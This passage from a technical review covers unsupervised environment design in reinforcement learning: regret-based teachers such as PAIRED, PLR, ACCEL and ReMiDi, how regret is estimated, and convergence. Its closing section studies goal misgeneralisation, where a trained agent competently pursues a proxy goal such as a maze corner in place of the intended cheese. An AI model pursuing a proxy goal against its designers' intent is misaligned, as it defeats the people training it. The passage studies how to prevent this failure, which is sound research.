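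The antagonist must also be able to use a different policy in each level. In the earlier example with three policies and two conditions, an antagonist that knows the condition can use policy 1 in A and policy 3 in B. If both conditions are equally likely, it averages 6.5 and the protagonist averages at most 5, so the gap is at least 1.5, which is the minimax regret over mixtures of policies. An antagonist that doesn't know the condition also averages at most 5. The protagonist can then match it and reduce the teacher's reward to zero, even though the protagonist's largest regret is still at least 1.5.

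The theorem describes where training could end. Training may not get there, even when an equilibrium with these properties exists, because games between several learning agents don't always converge.

### When minimax regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, under three assumptions:

- Every return is clearly a success or a failure.
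- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group.
- Some policy succeeds in every level in which any policy can.

The policy in the last assumption always has regret smaller than the gap. In levels where it succeeds, its regret is at most the spread among successes, and in levels where it fails, every other policy fails too. A policy that fails in a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap, so minimax regret can't select it.

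Maximin offers no such guarantee. If one policy returns 0 in each of two levels and another returns 100 in one and −1 in the other, maximin selects the first policy, which never succeeds, because its worst return is higher.

The assumptions are strong, however, and the maze rewards violate the one about the gap. Successes earn between 0.1 and 1, a spread of 0.9, while the gap between the worst success and a failure is only 0.1. A policy that fails in the maze with the goal 200 steps away has a regret of 0.28 there. Lowering the time penalty from 0.9 to 0.4 would satisfy the assumption, as long as later rewards are not discounted.

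The guarantee also covers only policies that don't randomise. In the earlier example with one safe policy and five risky ones, the safe policy has a regret of 25 and a random choice among the risky ones has an expected regret of 20. Minimax regret therefore ranks the random choice above the safe policy, even though the random choice fails one time in five.

### The maze and hopper experiments

In their 2020 experiments, Dennis and colleagues trained agents that could see only a 5-by-5 area of the maze, and then tested them on mazes designed by people. They trained each method with five seeds and gave each resulting policy ten trials per maze. The two hardest tests had these success rates:

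| Teacher | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Return-minimising | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

During training, PAIRED's protagonist learned to solve steadily longer mazes, while progress under the other two teachers stalled. But the comparison with domain randomisation was uneven. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports that domain randomisation had a budget of 25 blocks per maze and PAIRED had 50. When both had 50, PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation, because random mazes with that many blocks were complex enough to produce robust policies.

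With 25 blocks and ten runs for each method, the average return over eight test mazes was 0.4 for domain randomisation, 0.2 for PAIRED and 0.0 for the return-minimising teacher. These experiments are good evidence that a teacher should maximise regret rather than minimise return, but they don't show that PAIRED's teacher is better than random sampling.

The hopper experiment, which used a simulated one-legged robot, compared only the two adversarial teachers. Each teacher applied extra torque to the robot's joints at every time step. Dennis and colleagues limited this torque to a tenth of the robot's strength at first and raised the limit to the robot's full strength over 300 iterations. The return-minimising teacher then made the task impossible, and the robot's return stayed at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's teacher kept the task feasible, and the policy it trained performed better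 under changes in the robot's mass and in friction.

PAIRED's results in the fairer maze comparison may be weak because its teacher is hard to train. The teacher places up to 52 objects before it receives any reward, so it is hard to work out which of them made the level useful. The choice of actions given to the teacher also matters. When Dennis and colleagues had it fill all 169 cells in order, choosing what to put in each, the protagonist learned to solve paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual design. They suspect that the untrained teacher mostly produced impossible mazes, which gave the teacher nothing to learn from.

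*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a generator that receives rewards more often. Combined with a new estimate of regret, the generator consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments.

### Storing random levels with high regret

Prioritised level replay (PLR) avoids training a teacher. It draws levels at random and keeps the most useful ones for repeated practice. Jiang and colleagues developed a robust version, which in each round does one of two things, chosen at random:

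- It draws a new random level and lets the learner attempt it without updating the policy. If the estimated regret is high enough, the level goes into a store of limited size and replaces another if the store is full.
- It picks a stored level, favouring those with high estimated regret and those it hasn't used for a long time. The learner trains on this level, and the algorithm updates the estimate.

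The original version of PLR also trained the learner on the new random levels. Jiang and colleagues removed this step because it can move the learner away from the minimax regret policy. The table below adapts their example, with two special levels and many ordinary ones.

| | Return in special level 1 | Return in special level 2 | Return in each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
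| Policy 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Policy 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Policy 4 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The minimax regret solution mixes policies 1 and 2 equally. Its expected regret is 5 in each special level and 3 in the ordinary ones. Suppose half of the training levels come from a regret-maximising teacher, which alternates between the special levels, and half are random, and so nearly always ordinary. Policies 1 and 2 then have an average return of about 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, and policies 3 and 4 have one of about 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3. The learner therefore switches to an equal mixture of policies 3 and 4, which raises its regret in each special level from 5 to 7.

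Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on this effect. If a fraction p of training comes from the regret-maximising teacher, the learner's largest regret at equilibrium exceeds the minimum by at most

2 × (range of possible returns) × (1 − p).

This excess is a fifth of the range at p = 0.9 and the whole range at p = 0.5, where the guarantee is empty. Training only on stored levels corresponds to p = 1 and removes the excess, so the learner gets a stronger guarantee from less data. The guarantee still requires an equilibrium and accurate regret scores, and the scores used in practice contain errors.

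In the 25-block mazes, robust PLR had an average return of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the original version, with half as many learner updates. With the same number of updates, it reached 0.7. Jiang and colleagues also tested the methods on car racing. The teacher drew closed tracks using up to 12 control points, and the tests were copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which are too intricate to draw with 12 points. Robust PLR again beat the original with half as many updates, and domain randomisation did moderately well. PAIRED's teacher increasingly produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on easy tracks.

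Combining PAIRED's teacher with a store of earlier levels raised PAIRED's average return in the mazes from 0.2 to 0.4, the same as domain randomisation. It also clearly improved PAIRED's driving, though the driving was still worse than with domain randomisation.

Robust PLR can find any level that its random generator produces reasonably often, but it can't use the levels it finds to make new ones. If the generator places blocks at random in 50 of a maze's 169 cells, a particular straight wall of ten blocks appears about once in 390,000 mazes. PAIRED's teacher could in principle learn to build such walls, but it adapts slowly because it also learns by trial and error.

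### Editing levels

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, an algorithm that builds up complex levels through small changes. ACCEL adds one step to robust PLR. After the learner trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random edits to it, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the goal. The learner attempts the edited level without training on it, and ACCEL stores the level if its estimated regret is high. At equilibrium, ACCEL has the same minimax regret guarantee as robust PLR.

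If a maze already has nine blocks of the ten-block wall, adding one block to a random free cell completes the wall about once in 120 attempts. The incomplete wall has to stay in the store until then, so it must already cause high regret. ACCEL relies on small edits usually changing the regret only a little. A block that closes the only path to the goal is an exception. It reduces the regret to zero, and ACCEL discards the edited maze.

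In the maze experiments, ACCEL started with empty rooms and soon produced mazes with more blocks and longer solutions than the other methods did. Parker-Holder and colleagues then tested the policies on mazes of 51 by 51 cells, much larger than any in training. ACCEL's policies solved 53%, robust PLR's solved 25%, and the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a strategy that works in any maze whose walls are all connected.

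A second test used a simulated two-legged robot on rough ground, where eight parameters controlled features such as pits and stumps. ACCEL reached almost 75% of the maximum return, nearly three times as much as robust PLR. Editing improved results in both tests even when the initial levels were random. Starting with simple levels mattered more for the robot than for the mazes.

ACCEL can't generate features that its free parameters leave out. After training in a version of the robot test with five parameters and no stairs, its policies crossed stairs in only 12% of attempts, although they completed a general obstacle course in 65%. Robust PLR's policies crossed stairs in 2%. ACCEL also needs suitable levels to start from, and Parker-Holder and colleagues note that easy levels may be complicated to design in some tasks, such as hide-and-seek.

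More recent evidence also favours adaptive teachers over purely random levels. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) found that PLR earned higher returns than domain randomisation after two billion steps in Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks.

### Language models that write environments

The teachers described so far choose values for parameters that a person defined in advance. A language model can instead write a level as a program, which may also change the environment's rules. Two systems published in 2026 use this approach, though neither maximises regret.

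Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write both the environments and the policies as Python code. Each round has these steps:

1. The model writes several variants of the latest policy, and the algorithm keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
2. The algorithm runs every policy so far in every environment so far and records the success rates.
3. It calculates the random mixture of policies with the highest worst-case success rate over these environments.
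4. The model writes several variants of the newest environment, and the algorithm keeps the one in which the mixture does worst.

The teacher here minimises return, so it would score well by generating impossible environments. Sygkounas and colleagues prevent this by restricting the model to helper functions that ensure each environment is solvable, and they suggest minimax regret as a more principled alternative for future work. The two objectives coincide if, for each environment, some policy in the collection always succeeds, but they can differ in harder tasks where even the best policies sometimes fail.

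The tests compared the calculated mixture with the latest policy alone and with a mixture that gives every policy equal probability. In a driving simulator, in a town not used in training, the calculated mixture succeeded 71% of the time, the latest policy 62% and the equal mixture 13%. On three standard maze tasks, the calculated mixture and the latest policy both succeeded every time. Each figure is an average over only two runs, so the 9-point difference in the driving test may be due to chance.

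These results are about how to combine policies and don't show how the teacher compares with domain randomisation or a regret-maximising teacher. In a further test, GPT-5.2 failed when it had to write policies for the hardest environments without first working through the easier ones, which supports gradual training.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses a language model only as the teacher. The learner is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent in Craftax, a game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight their way down to deeper floors. The system, DiCode, selects levels by learnability, which is p × (1 − p) for a level that the learner solves with probability p. Learnability is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels that the learner always or never solves. Like regret, it is zero for impossible levels, but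 selecting levels by learnability has no minimax regret guarantee.

DiCode starts from a level that the learner solves at least half the time and whose existing variants, if any, are still too hard. The language model Qwen3-235B receives a description of this level and the learner's success rates, then describes a new variant and writes its code. It can change the map, the starting equipment, the rules of combat and the goal. For example, one early level gave the learner ready-made workstations and extra resources for making iron armour, and a later variant took them away. A short trial run filters out code that doesn't work. A fifth of all training uses the original game.

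After two billion steps, Mitsides and colleagues tested the policies on 1,024 new worlds from the original game. They used eight runs each for DiCode and ordinary training, and five for each modified version.

| Training method | Mean return |
|---|---|
| DiCode | 48.55 |
| DiCode with starting levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| DiCode with an 80-billion-parameter language model | 45.88 |
| DiCode with a 30-billion-parameter language model | 44.38 |
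| DiCode with the language model choosing only goals | 42.82 |
| Ordinary training on the game | 41.59 |
| DiCode without information about the learner or the starting level | 41.12 |

DiCode's learners beat two late-game enemies, the gnome warrior and the gnome archer, in 15% and 11% of games, while learners trained with other methods never did. Choosing the starting levels at random lowered mean return by only about 2 points but reduced both success rates to below 1%. When the language model had no information about the learner, training on its levels worked no better than ordinary training, so writing varied environments was not enough by itself.

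PLR, domain randomisation and a method that selects random levels by learnability did no better than ordinary training in this experiment. These methods could choose only the terrain layout, while DiCode could also change the rules and the starting equipment, so the comparison doesn't show that learnability is a better criterion than regret. The test worlds also came from the same distribution as the original game, so DiCode's higher score is evidence of faster learning, not of robustness to distribution shift.

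In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), the teacher is a coding agent that builds scenes for navigation tasks and adapts their difficulty to the learner's results. This worked better than training in fixed environments. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) applies the idea to language models that use a command line. Two Qwen3.6 models trained on generated environments of increasing difficulty outperformed versions trained with co-evolution or with an ensemble of environments.

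## How teachers estimate regret and why training can stall

In a simple maze, a program can calculate the best achievable return from the shortest path to the goal. In most environments, a regret-maximising teacher has to estimate it, and a bad estimate can keep the learner practising levels it has already mastered. Even with exact regret, training can get stuck on levels where no policy can lower the regret, or the teacher and learner can keep adapting to each other without ever reaching an equilibrium.

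### Three estimates

PAIRED estimates regret by the antagonist gap, which is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist and rely on the learner's value function, a part of its network that predicts at each step how much return is still to come. Let V(t) be the prediction at step t. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is

average over all steps of [R_max − V(t)],

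where R_max is the highest return the learner has ever had on the level. Positive value loss (PVL) is

average over all steps of max(A(t), 0), with A(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

Here δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t) is how much better step t went than predicted. The reward is r(t), γ is the discount on later rewards, and λ sets how much weight later steps get. If γ and λ are both 1 and the only reward comes at the end, the intermediate predictions cancel and A(t) is the final return minus V(t).

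On a level that a good policy always solves, where success earns 1 and failure earns 0, a learner with success rate p has a regret of 1 − p. Suppose the value function predicts the same value V at every step. This prediction may be accurate, so that V = p, or stuck at 0.6 because the network can't distinguish this level from others. Averaged over many attempts, the scores are as follows.

| Success rate | True regret | PVL, accurate V | MaxMC, accurate V | PVL, V = 0.6 | MaxMC, V = 0.6 |
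|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When predictions are accurate, MaxMC equals the true regret once the learner has solved the level, while PVL is too low except on mastered levels, because only successes count towards it. Both scores are zero if the learner has never solved the level, although regret is highest then. If the prediction is stuck at 0.6, PVL rises with the success rate, so it is highest on mastered levels, and MaxMC is the same for a level solved once as for one solved every time.

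The antagonist gap doesn't depend on a value function. Here it equals the true regret if the antagonist succeeds at least once, but if the antagonist always fails, the gap is −p and the teacher has no incentive to choose the level.

Random rewards can instead make the estimates too high. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether a level's reward is 1 or 0, whatever the policy does. Every policy then has zero regret and an average reward of 0.5. But the best of four attempts by an antagonist averages 0.94, which gives an antagonist gap of 0.44.

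### What the scores track in practice

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined these scores in JaxNav, a simulated task in which a wheeled robot navigates to a goal using distance sensors. They took the best policy trained by PLR with MaxMC and collected 2,500 random levels on which its success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate. PVL was somewhat higher for levels of medium difficulty, but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored just as high. The abstract makes the stronger claim that the approximations correlate with success rate and not with regret.

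Averaged over training, learners already solved the levels in PLR's store about 85% of the time and those in ACCEL's store 94% to 97% of the time. They were therefore practising mostly on levels from which they had little left to learn. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function causes this, since a robot that sees only its surroundings can't predict its return well.

Their alternative is to measure the success rate p directly and score each level by its learnability, p(1 − p), the score that DiCode later used. They interpret p as the chance of a useful experience and 1 − p as the room for improvement. PVL has the same value in the table when its predictions are accurate, but learnability needs no predictions. Their algorithm, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), works as follows:

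1. Draw several thousand random levels (5,000 in JaxNav) and run the current policy on each of them without updating it.
2. Store the levels with the highest learnability, 100 of them in JaxNav.
3. Train on these levels for a fixed number of updates, such as 50, mixing in new random levels if desired, and then return to step 1.

The stored levels had an average success rate of 59% and a learnability of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25. The extra attempts add little time when a graphics processor runs thousands at once. One JaxNav run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for domain randomisation or ordinary PLR and 84 for robust PLR.

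SFL was compared with domain randomisation and PLR in four settings, and with ACCEL in three of them. In JaxNav with one robot, all methods had similar average success on random solvable levels, but SFL did better on each method's hardest levels. The same was true in the standard mazes, where most methods also performed similarly on hand-designed mazes. In JaxNav with four robots, SFL was clearly ahead, and the regret-based teachers did not beat domain randomisation. SFL also beat PLR and domain randomisation in XLand-Minigrid, a collection of grid worlds with varying rules and goals.

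To test regret separately from its estimates, Rutherford and colleagues gave a teacher only solvable JaxNav levels and scored them by 1 − p, which is close to true regret. This teacher matched SFL, so the estimates were the main problem there. The same score did badly when impossible levels were included, because 1 − p is 1 on those levels. But in XLand-Minigrid, a score close to true regret did worse than learnability, so accurate regret is not always the best guide to what a learner should practise.

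Learnability has drawbacks too. A level solved 10% of the time and one solved 90% of the time both score 0.09, although their regrets are 0.9 and 0.1. SFL therefore loses the minimax regret guarantee. It also requires outcomes that are either success or failure, and it depends on random sampling to find useful levels.

### Better estimates

A failed attempt can also contain information about regret. Mead and colleagues base their estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA), on the best position the learner reached. In a level without chance events, a policy could repeat the first t moves and then continue as the learner normally does. Ignoring discounting, the best achievable return is therefore at least the reward collected up to step t plus V(t), so

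regret ≥ the highest value of [reward up to step t + V(t)] − V(0).

Suppose the learner's predicted return is 0.3 at the start and 0.8 when the goal comes into view, but the learner then turns the wrong way and fails. The learner's regret is at least 0.5 if the predictions are right. PVL scores this attempt zero when γ and λ are 1, because the final return was below every prediction.

The predictions can be too high, which breaks the bound. Mead and colleagues reduce the effect of this error by looking only a limited number of steps ahead. From each step, they take the highest value within that window and subtract the estimate at its end, then average over windows of different lengths and over all steps. They also set the score to zero if the learner has never solved the level. This excludes impossible levels, but also solvable ones that are still too hard.

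Mead and colleagues' generator, DEGen, builds each maze while the learner explores it, filling in only the cells that come into view. The teacher can then receive a reward for each part of the maze, and no reward depends on cells the learner never saw. They tested DEGen in ordinary mazes and in mazes where the learner must fetch a key and unlock a door. The table gives average success rates on eight test mazes, with eight runs per method.

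| Method | Ordinary mazes | Mazes with a locked door |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 52% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% |

Changing only the score raised PLR's success rate with locked doors from 29% to 84%, a much larger effect than replacing ACCEL with DEGen. The generator mattered more in larger mazes. After training on 21-by-21 grids, DEGen reached 80%, PLR 43% and ACCEL 31%, all with MNA. On 17-by-17 grids, however, DEGen and PLR did about equally well, at 78% and 77%. DEGen also took about 26 hours per run, compared with 7 for PLR.

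In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, however, both PLR and ACCEL did better with MaxMC than with MNA. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are hard, so Mead and colleagues suggest that a score favouring difficult levels is less useful there.

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict what the learner will observe next, and estimates regret as PVL plus a weight times the model's average prediction error. The reasoning is that regret also depends on how well the learner can foresee the consequences of its actions, which PVL doesn't measure directly. But a level full of random events would have a high prediction error even if the learner already played it as well as possible.

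TRACED also estimates whether practising one level helps with others. After training on a level, it records the average fall in estimated regret across the levels it replays next, and adds a multiple of this average to the level's score. The rest of the algorithm is the same as ACCEL. On 12 test mazes, TRACED's average success rate after 10,000 updates was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and training took about 6% longer.

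| Version, after 10,000 updates | Success in mazes | Return of two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Full TRACED | 70% | 90 |
| Without prediction error | 60% | 62 |
| Without the estimate of transfer between levels | 50% | 78 |

These are averages over five runs, with standard errors of 4 to 10 percentage points in the mazes and 11 to 18 points of return for the robot. ACCEL's return with the robot was 50. Removing the transfer estimate lowered performance more in the mazes, while removing the prediction error lowered it more with the robot, so it is unclear which addition matters more. Performance also depends heavily on the weights, and success in the mazes fell to 7% when Cho and colleagues multiplied the weight on prediction error by 100.

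### Regret that no policy can remove

Training can stall even when the teacher knows the exact regret of every level. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a T-shaped maze that has an invisible goal at the left or right end. The learner earns 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for the other. The best policy for the left version always turns left and earns 1, but a learner that can't tell the versions apart can do no better in the worst case than choose at random. Its average return is then 0, so its regret is 1 in both versions, and further training can't lower this worst-case regret.

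The teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, in which reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, even for a learner that always fails. A teacher that maximises regret therefore converges to using only the two T-shaped mazes, and the learner gets no practice in the ordinary ones. A policy that guesses in the T-shaped mazes has a largest regret of 1 whether it solves all the ordinary mazes or none of them, so minimax regret ranks both kinds of policy equally.

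Switching to learnability doesn't necessarily help. A learner that guesses succeeds 50% of the time in each T-shaped maze, so each maze gets the maximum learnability of 0.25 even though the learner has nothing left to learn.

Beukman and colleagues refine the objective by solving a series of games:

1. Find an equilibrium of the usual minimax regret game, and note which levels the teacher uses.
2. Fix what the policy does after every sequence of observations and actions that can occur when it plays those levels.
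3. Remove those levels from the teacher's options and solve the game for the remaining levels. The learner may change its behaviour only where step 2 has not fixed it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, adding the newly used levels each time, until the teacher has used every level.

In the example, the first game fixes the learner's policy in the T-shaped mazes as random guessing. The second game contains only ordinary mazes, which the learner can now master because they look different from the T-shaped ones.

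Beukman and colleagues prove that the policy remains a minimax regret policy after every round and that its regret on the levels already used doesn't change. They also prove that its largest regret on the levels not yet used never rises, because the previous policy is still available in the new game. This doesn't guarantee the lowest possible regret on the remaining levels, since the behaviour fixed earlier may increase regret there.

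Applying minimax regret afresh after every observation can break the overall guarantee. In another of the paper's examples, the learner sees a signal that correctly identifies one of two situations 99 times in 100, and then bets $100 on which situation it is in. Betting with the signal earns $98 on average in either situation, so the expected regret is $2. If the learner instead applies minimax regret after seeing the signal, it tosses a coin, because both situations are still possible and the rule ignores their probabilities. Its expected regret is then $100. The refinement avoids this by changing behaviour only in circumstances that never arose in earlier rounds.

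Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this procedure with several stores of levels. It runs robust PLR on the first store for a fixed number of iterations. It then starts a new store and rejects any level that the learner can't distinguish from one in an earlier store. A single policy learns throughout, but only from the parts of each attempt that are distinguishable from earlier levels.

The experiments used perfect regret, except in the robot tests, where the best return came from a trained policy. The experiments deliberately included levels with regret that no policy could remove. In one game, the learner had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. When the correct lever was visible, the reward was 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other, so the regret was at most 2. When it was hidden, the rewards were 10 and −10, and random guessing had an expected regret of about 19.7. Robust PLR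 trained almost entirely on levels where the correct lever was hidden. When the lever was visible, it did little better than guessing, while ReMiDi always chose correctly. When the lever was hidden, both succeeded about one time in 64, so both met the minimax regret objective.

Another test mixed walking tasks for simulated robots with tasks that required guessing a hidden action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table shows the average walking return over ten runs.

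| Robot | Robust PLR | Return-minimising teacher | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

ReMiDi also solved more test mazes when the teacher could choose T-shaped mazes or blindfold the learner. None of these comparisons included domain randomisation. In the maze and lever experiments, half of the randomly generated levels were ordinary, so domain randomisation would not have stalled in the same way. The results are good evidence that ReMiDi fixes a weakness of regret-maximising teachers, but they don't show that it beats domain randomisation.

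In theory, the refinement takes a lot of computation, since it may require as many equilibria as there are levels. Beukman and colleagues stopped after two to four stores. ReMiDi must also determine whether a sequence of observations could have occurred in an earlier level. This is easy in the deterministic test environments, but elsewhere a developer might have to train a separate model for it. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of stalling has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on every level and partly because the regret estimates are inaccurate. Better estimates could therefore make stalling more common.

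### Why the game may not converge

The guarantees for PAIRED, robust PLR, ACCEL and ReMiDi all assume that training reaches an equilibrium. The T-shaped maze shows how it can fail to do so. Let p be the probability that the learner turns left and q the probability that the teacher puts the goal on the left. The learner's expected regret is

1 − 4(p − ½)(q − ½).

The equilibrium is p = q = ½. If the learner starts at p = 0.6, the teacher moves the goal to the right more often, so the learner begins to turn right more often. Once p falls below ½, the teacher starts to favour the left, and the cycle continues.

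If both players update at the same time with a step size of 0.05, each moves by a fifth of the other's distance from ½. Their combined distance from the equilibrium grows by about 2% per step until one of them reaches 0 or 1. If they take turns, they circle the equilibrium without getting closer.

In this small game, the average of all the learner's past policies does approach the equilibrium. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm uses this by choosing randomly among the models from all its rounds. However, a developer training one large neural network usually keeps only the latest version.

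Dennis and colleagues proved their theorem for a game with a finite number of policies and levels. In practice, both players are neural networks with millions of weights, and the regret is neither convex in the learner's weights nor concave in the teacher's. Small improvements by each player can therefore converge far from the best outcome or fail to converge.

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, change the game so that they can prove a form of convergence. They make three changes:

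- The teacher has no neural network. It assigns a probability to each level in a fixed, finite list.
- The teacher maximises expected regret plus α times the entropy of these probabilities, which rewards it for spreading them out.
- The teacher takes much larger steps than the learner.

The entropy term gives the teacher a single best reply, in which each level's probability is proportional to exp(regret/α), apart from a small minimum probability that the theorem requires. In the T-shaped maze with p = 0.6, the regret is 0.8 if the goal is on the left and 1.2 if it is on the right. With α = 0.2, the teacher puts the goal on the right 88% of the time. At p = 0.51, this falls to 55%. The pressure on the learner therefore weakens as p approaches ½. Without the entropy term, the teacher's best reply would jump from one side to the other as p crossed ½. Because the teacher adapts quickly, the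 learner in effect trains against the best reply to its current policy.

Let F be the value of this objective for a given policy when the teacher replies as well as possible. The theorem states that some policy visited during training has a gradient of F smaller than ε, after a number of iterations of order

Δℓ³/(α²ε²) + ℓ³/(αε⁴).

Here Δ is the improvement in F available from the starting policy, and ℓ bounds how fast the gradients can change. Once the second term dominates, halving ε takes 16 times as many iterations.

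This is the first convergence guarantee in the field, but it is much weaker than a guarantee of reaching a minimax regret policy. A small gradient means that small changes to the policy no longer help much, but the policy can still be far from the best one. The policy with the small gradient need not be the last one produced in training, and the theorem does not cover levels outside the list. The entropy term also changes the objective, so when the list has N levels, even a policy that minimises F can have a largest regret up to α ln N above the minimum. For N = 4,000 and α = 0.05, which are among the paper's settings, this bound is 0.41 on a scale where regret is at most about 1.

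The proof also requires exact regret or negative return as the score, a fixed list of levels and a basic training method. Monette and colleagues relaxed these requirements in their experiments because the basic version performed worse. Their practical algorithm, NCC, usually replaces low-scoring levels with new ones. It can also score levels with a version of learnability for tasks with more than two outcomes. This score multiplies the spread of returns on a level by a factor that is largest when the level's average return is close to the average over all stored levels.

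Over ten runs per method, NCC with exact regret did best on the hardest solvable mazes. In XLand-Minigrid, NCC achieved a considerably higher success rate than earlier methods, but only when it used learnability. In Craftax, NCC with learnability beat PLR and performed about as well as SFL, which also used learnability. The theorem doesn't cover learnability, so the strong results in XLand-Minigrid and Craftax came from versions without a guarantee. The listed XLand-Minigrid settings also set α to zero, which removes the entropy term that the proof depends on.

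Convergence doesn't prevent stalling either. With α = 0.05, the teacher is about a seventh as likely to choose an ordinary maze that the learner always fails, with a regret of 0.9, as a T-shaped maze with a regret of 1. Once the learner's regret in the ordinary maze falls to 0.5, the teacher is about 22,000 times less likely to choose it than the T-shaped maze. A larger α would keep ordinary mazes in training for longer, but Beukman and colleagues point out that stronger entropy regularisation doesn't solve the core problem, since the teacher would still spend much of its time on levels where the learner can't improve.

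## Rare training cases and policies that learn the wrong goal

An agent that fails in an unfamiliar maze has usually lost its way, but it may instead have navigated competently to the wrong place. Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable out of distribution but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

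Training that only improves an agent's skills can make a wrongly learned goal a bigger problem, because a more capable agent pursues it more effectively. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines the training objective, comparing maximising average return with minimax regret in theory and then in simulated mazes.

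### The cheese and the corner

In their main example, a simulated mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top left corner of the maze in nearly every training level. The mouse may learn the true goal, "go to the cheese", or it may learn "go to the corner", which is a proxy goal. A proxy goal is a reward function that favours much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels but very different behaviour in some other levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by whether they separate the two goals:

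- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a true return more than C below the best achievable one.

If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner, so training gives the mouse no reason to prefer the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can go to the corner and stay there until time runs out, without reaching the cheese. The definition is worded as "some policy" because a different policy that also heads for the corner might take the mouse through the cheese on the way.

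The constant C sets how large a shortfall counts as a failure. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), earlier work by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues formally defined goal-directedness but not what counts as low reward.

In a proxy-distinguishing shift, C-distinguishing levels have probability α in training and a higher probability β in testing, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

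### What near-optimal training guarantees

Let V(π, P) be the average true return of policy π when levels follow the distribution P, and let V*(P) be the highest average return that any policy can reach. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops at a policy within ε of optimal.

For average return, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy with

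V(π, training) ≥ V*(training) − ε and V(π, test) < V*(test) − βC

that is also optimal for the proxy goal in testing. To prove it, they construct a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. In testing, it loses more than C in a fraction β of the levels.

Minimax regret has a much stronger guarantee. If the largest regret of π is within ε of the lowest achievable one, then

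V(π, P) ≥ V*(P) − ε for every distribution P over the allowed levels.

The proof assumes that the learner can see the whole level. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the minimax regret is zero. A policy whose largest regret is within ε of this minimum has regret at most ε in every level, so its average regret is also at most ε under any distribution over levels.

Suppose α is 1%, ε is 0.01, and a mouse that always goes to the cheese earns 1 in every level (ignoring the small penalty for longer paths). A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 1 in 99% of training levels and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.99, so training for average return may stop there. If the cheese is never in the corner during testing, this mouse earns 0. A policy within 0.01 of minimax regret earns at least 0.99 in every level.

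Going to the cheese still has the higher average return, 1 against 0.99, so exact optimisation would find it. Training that stops short of the optimum can still learn the wrong goal. If testing uses only distinguishing levels, in the same proportions as in training, the earlier bound for reweighted data implies that regret grows by at most a factor of 1/α, which is 100 here. To guarantee a test regret of at most 0.01, a developer who maximises average return must therefore get within 0.0001 of the best training average.

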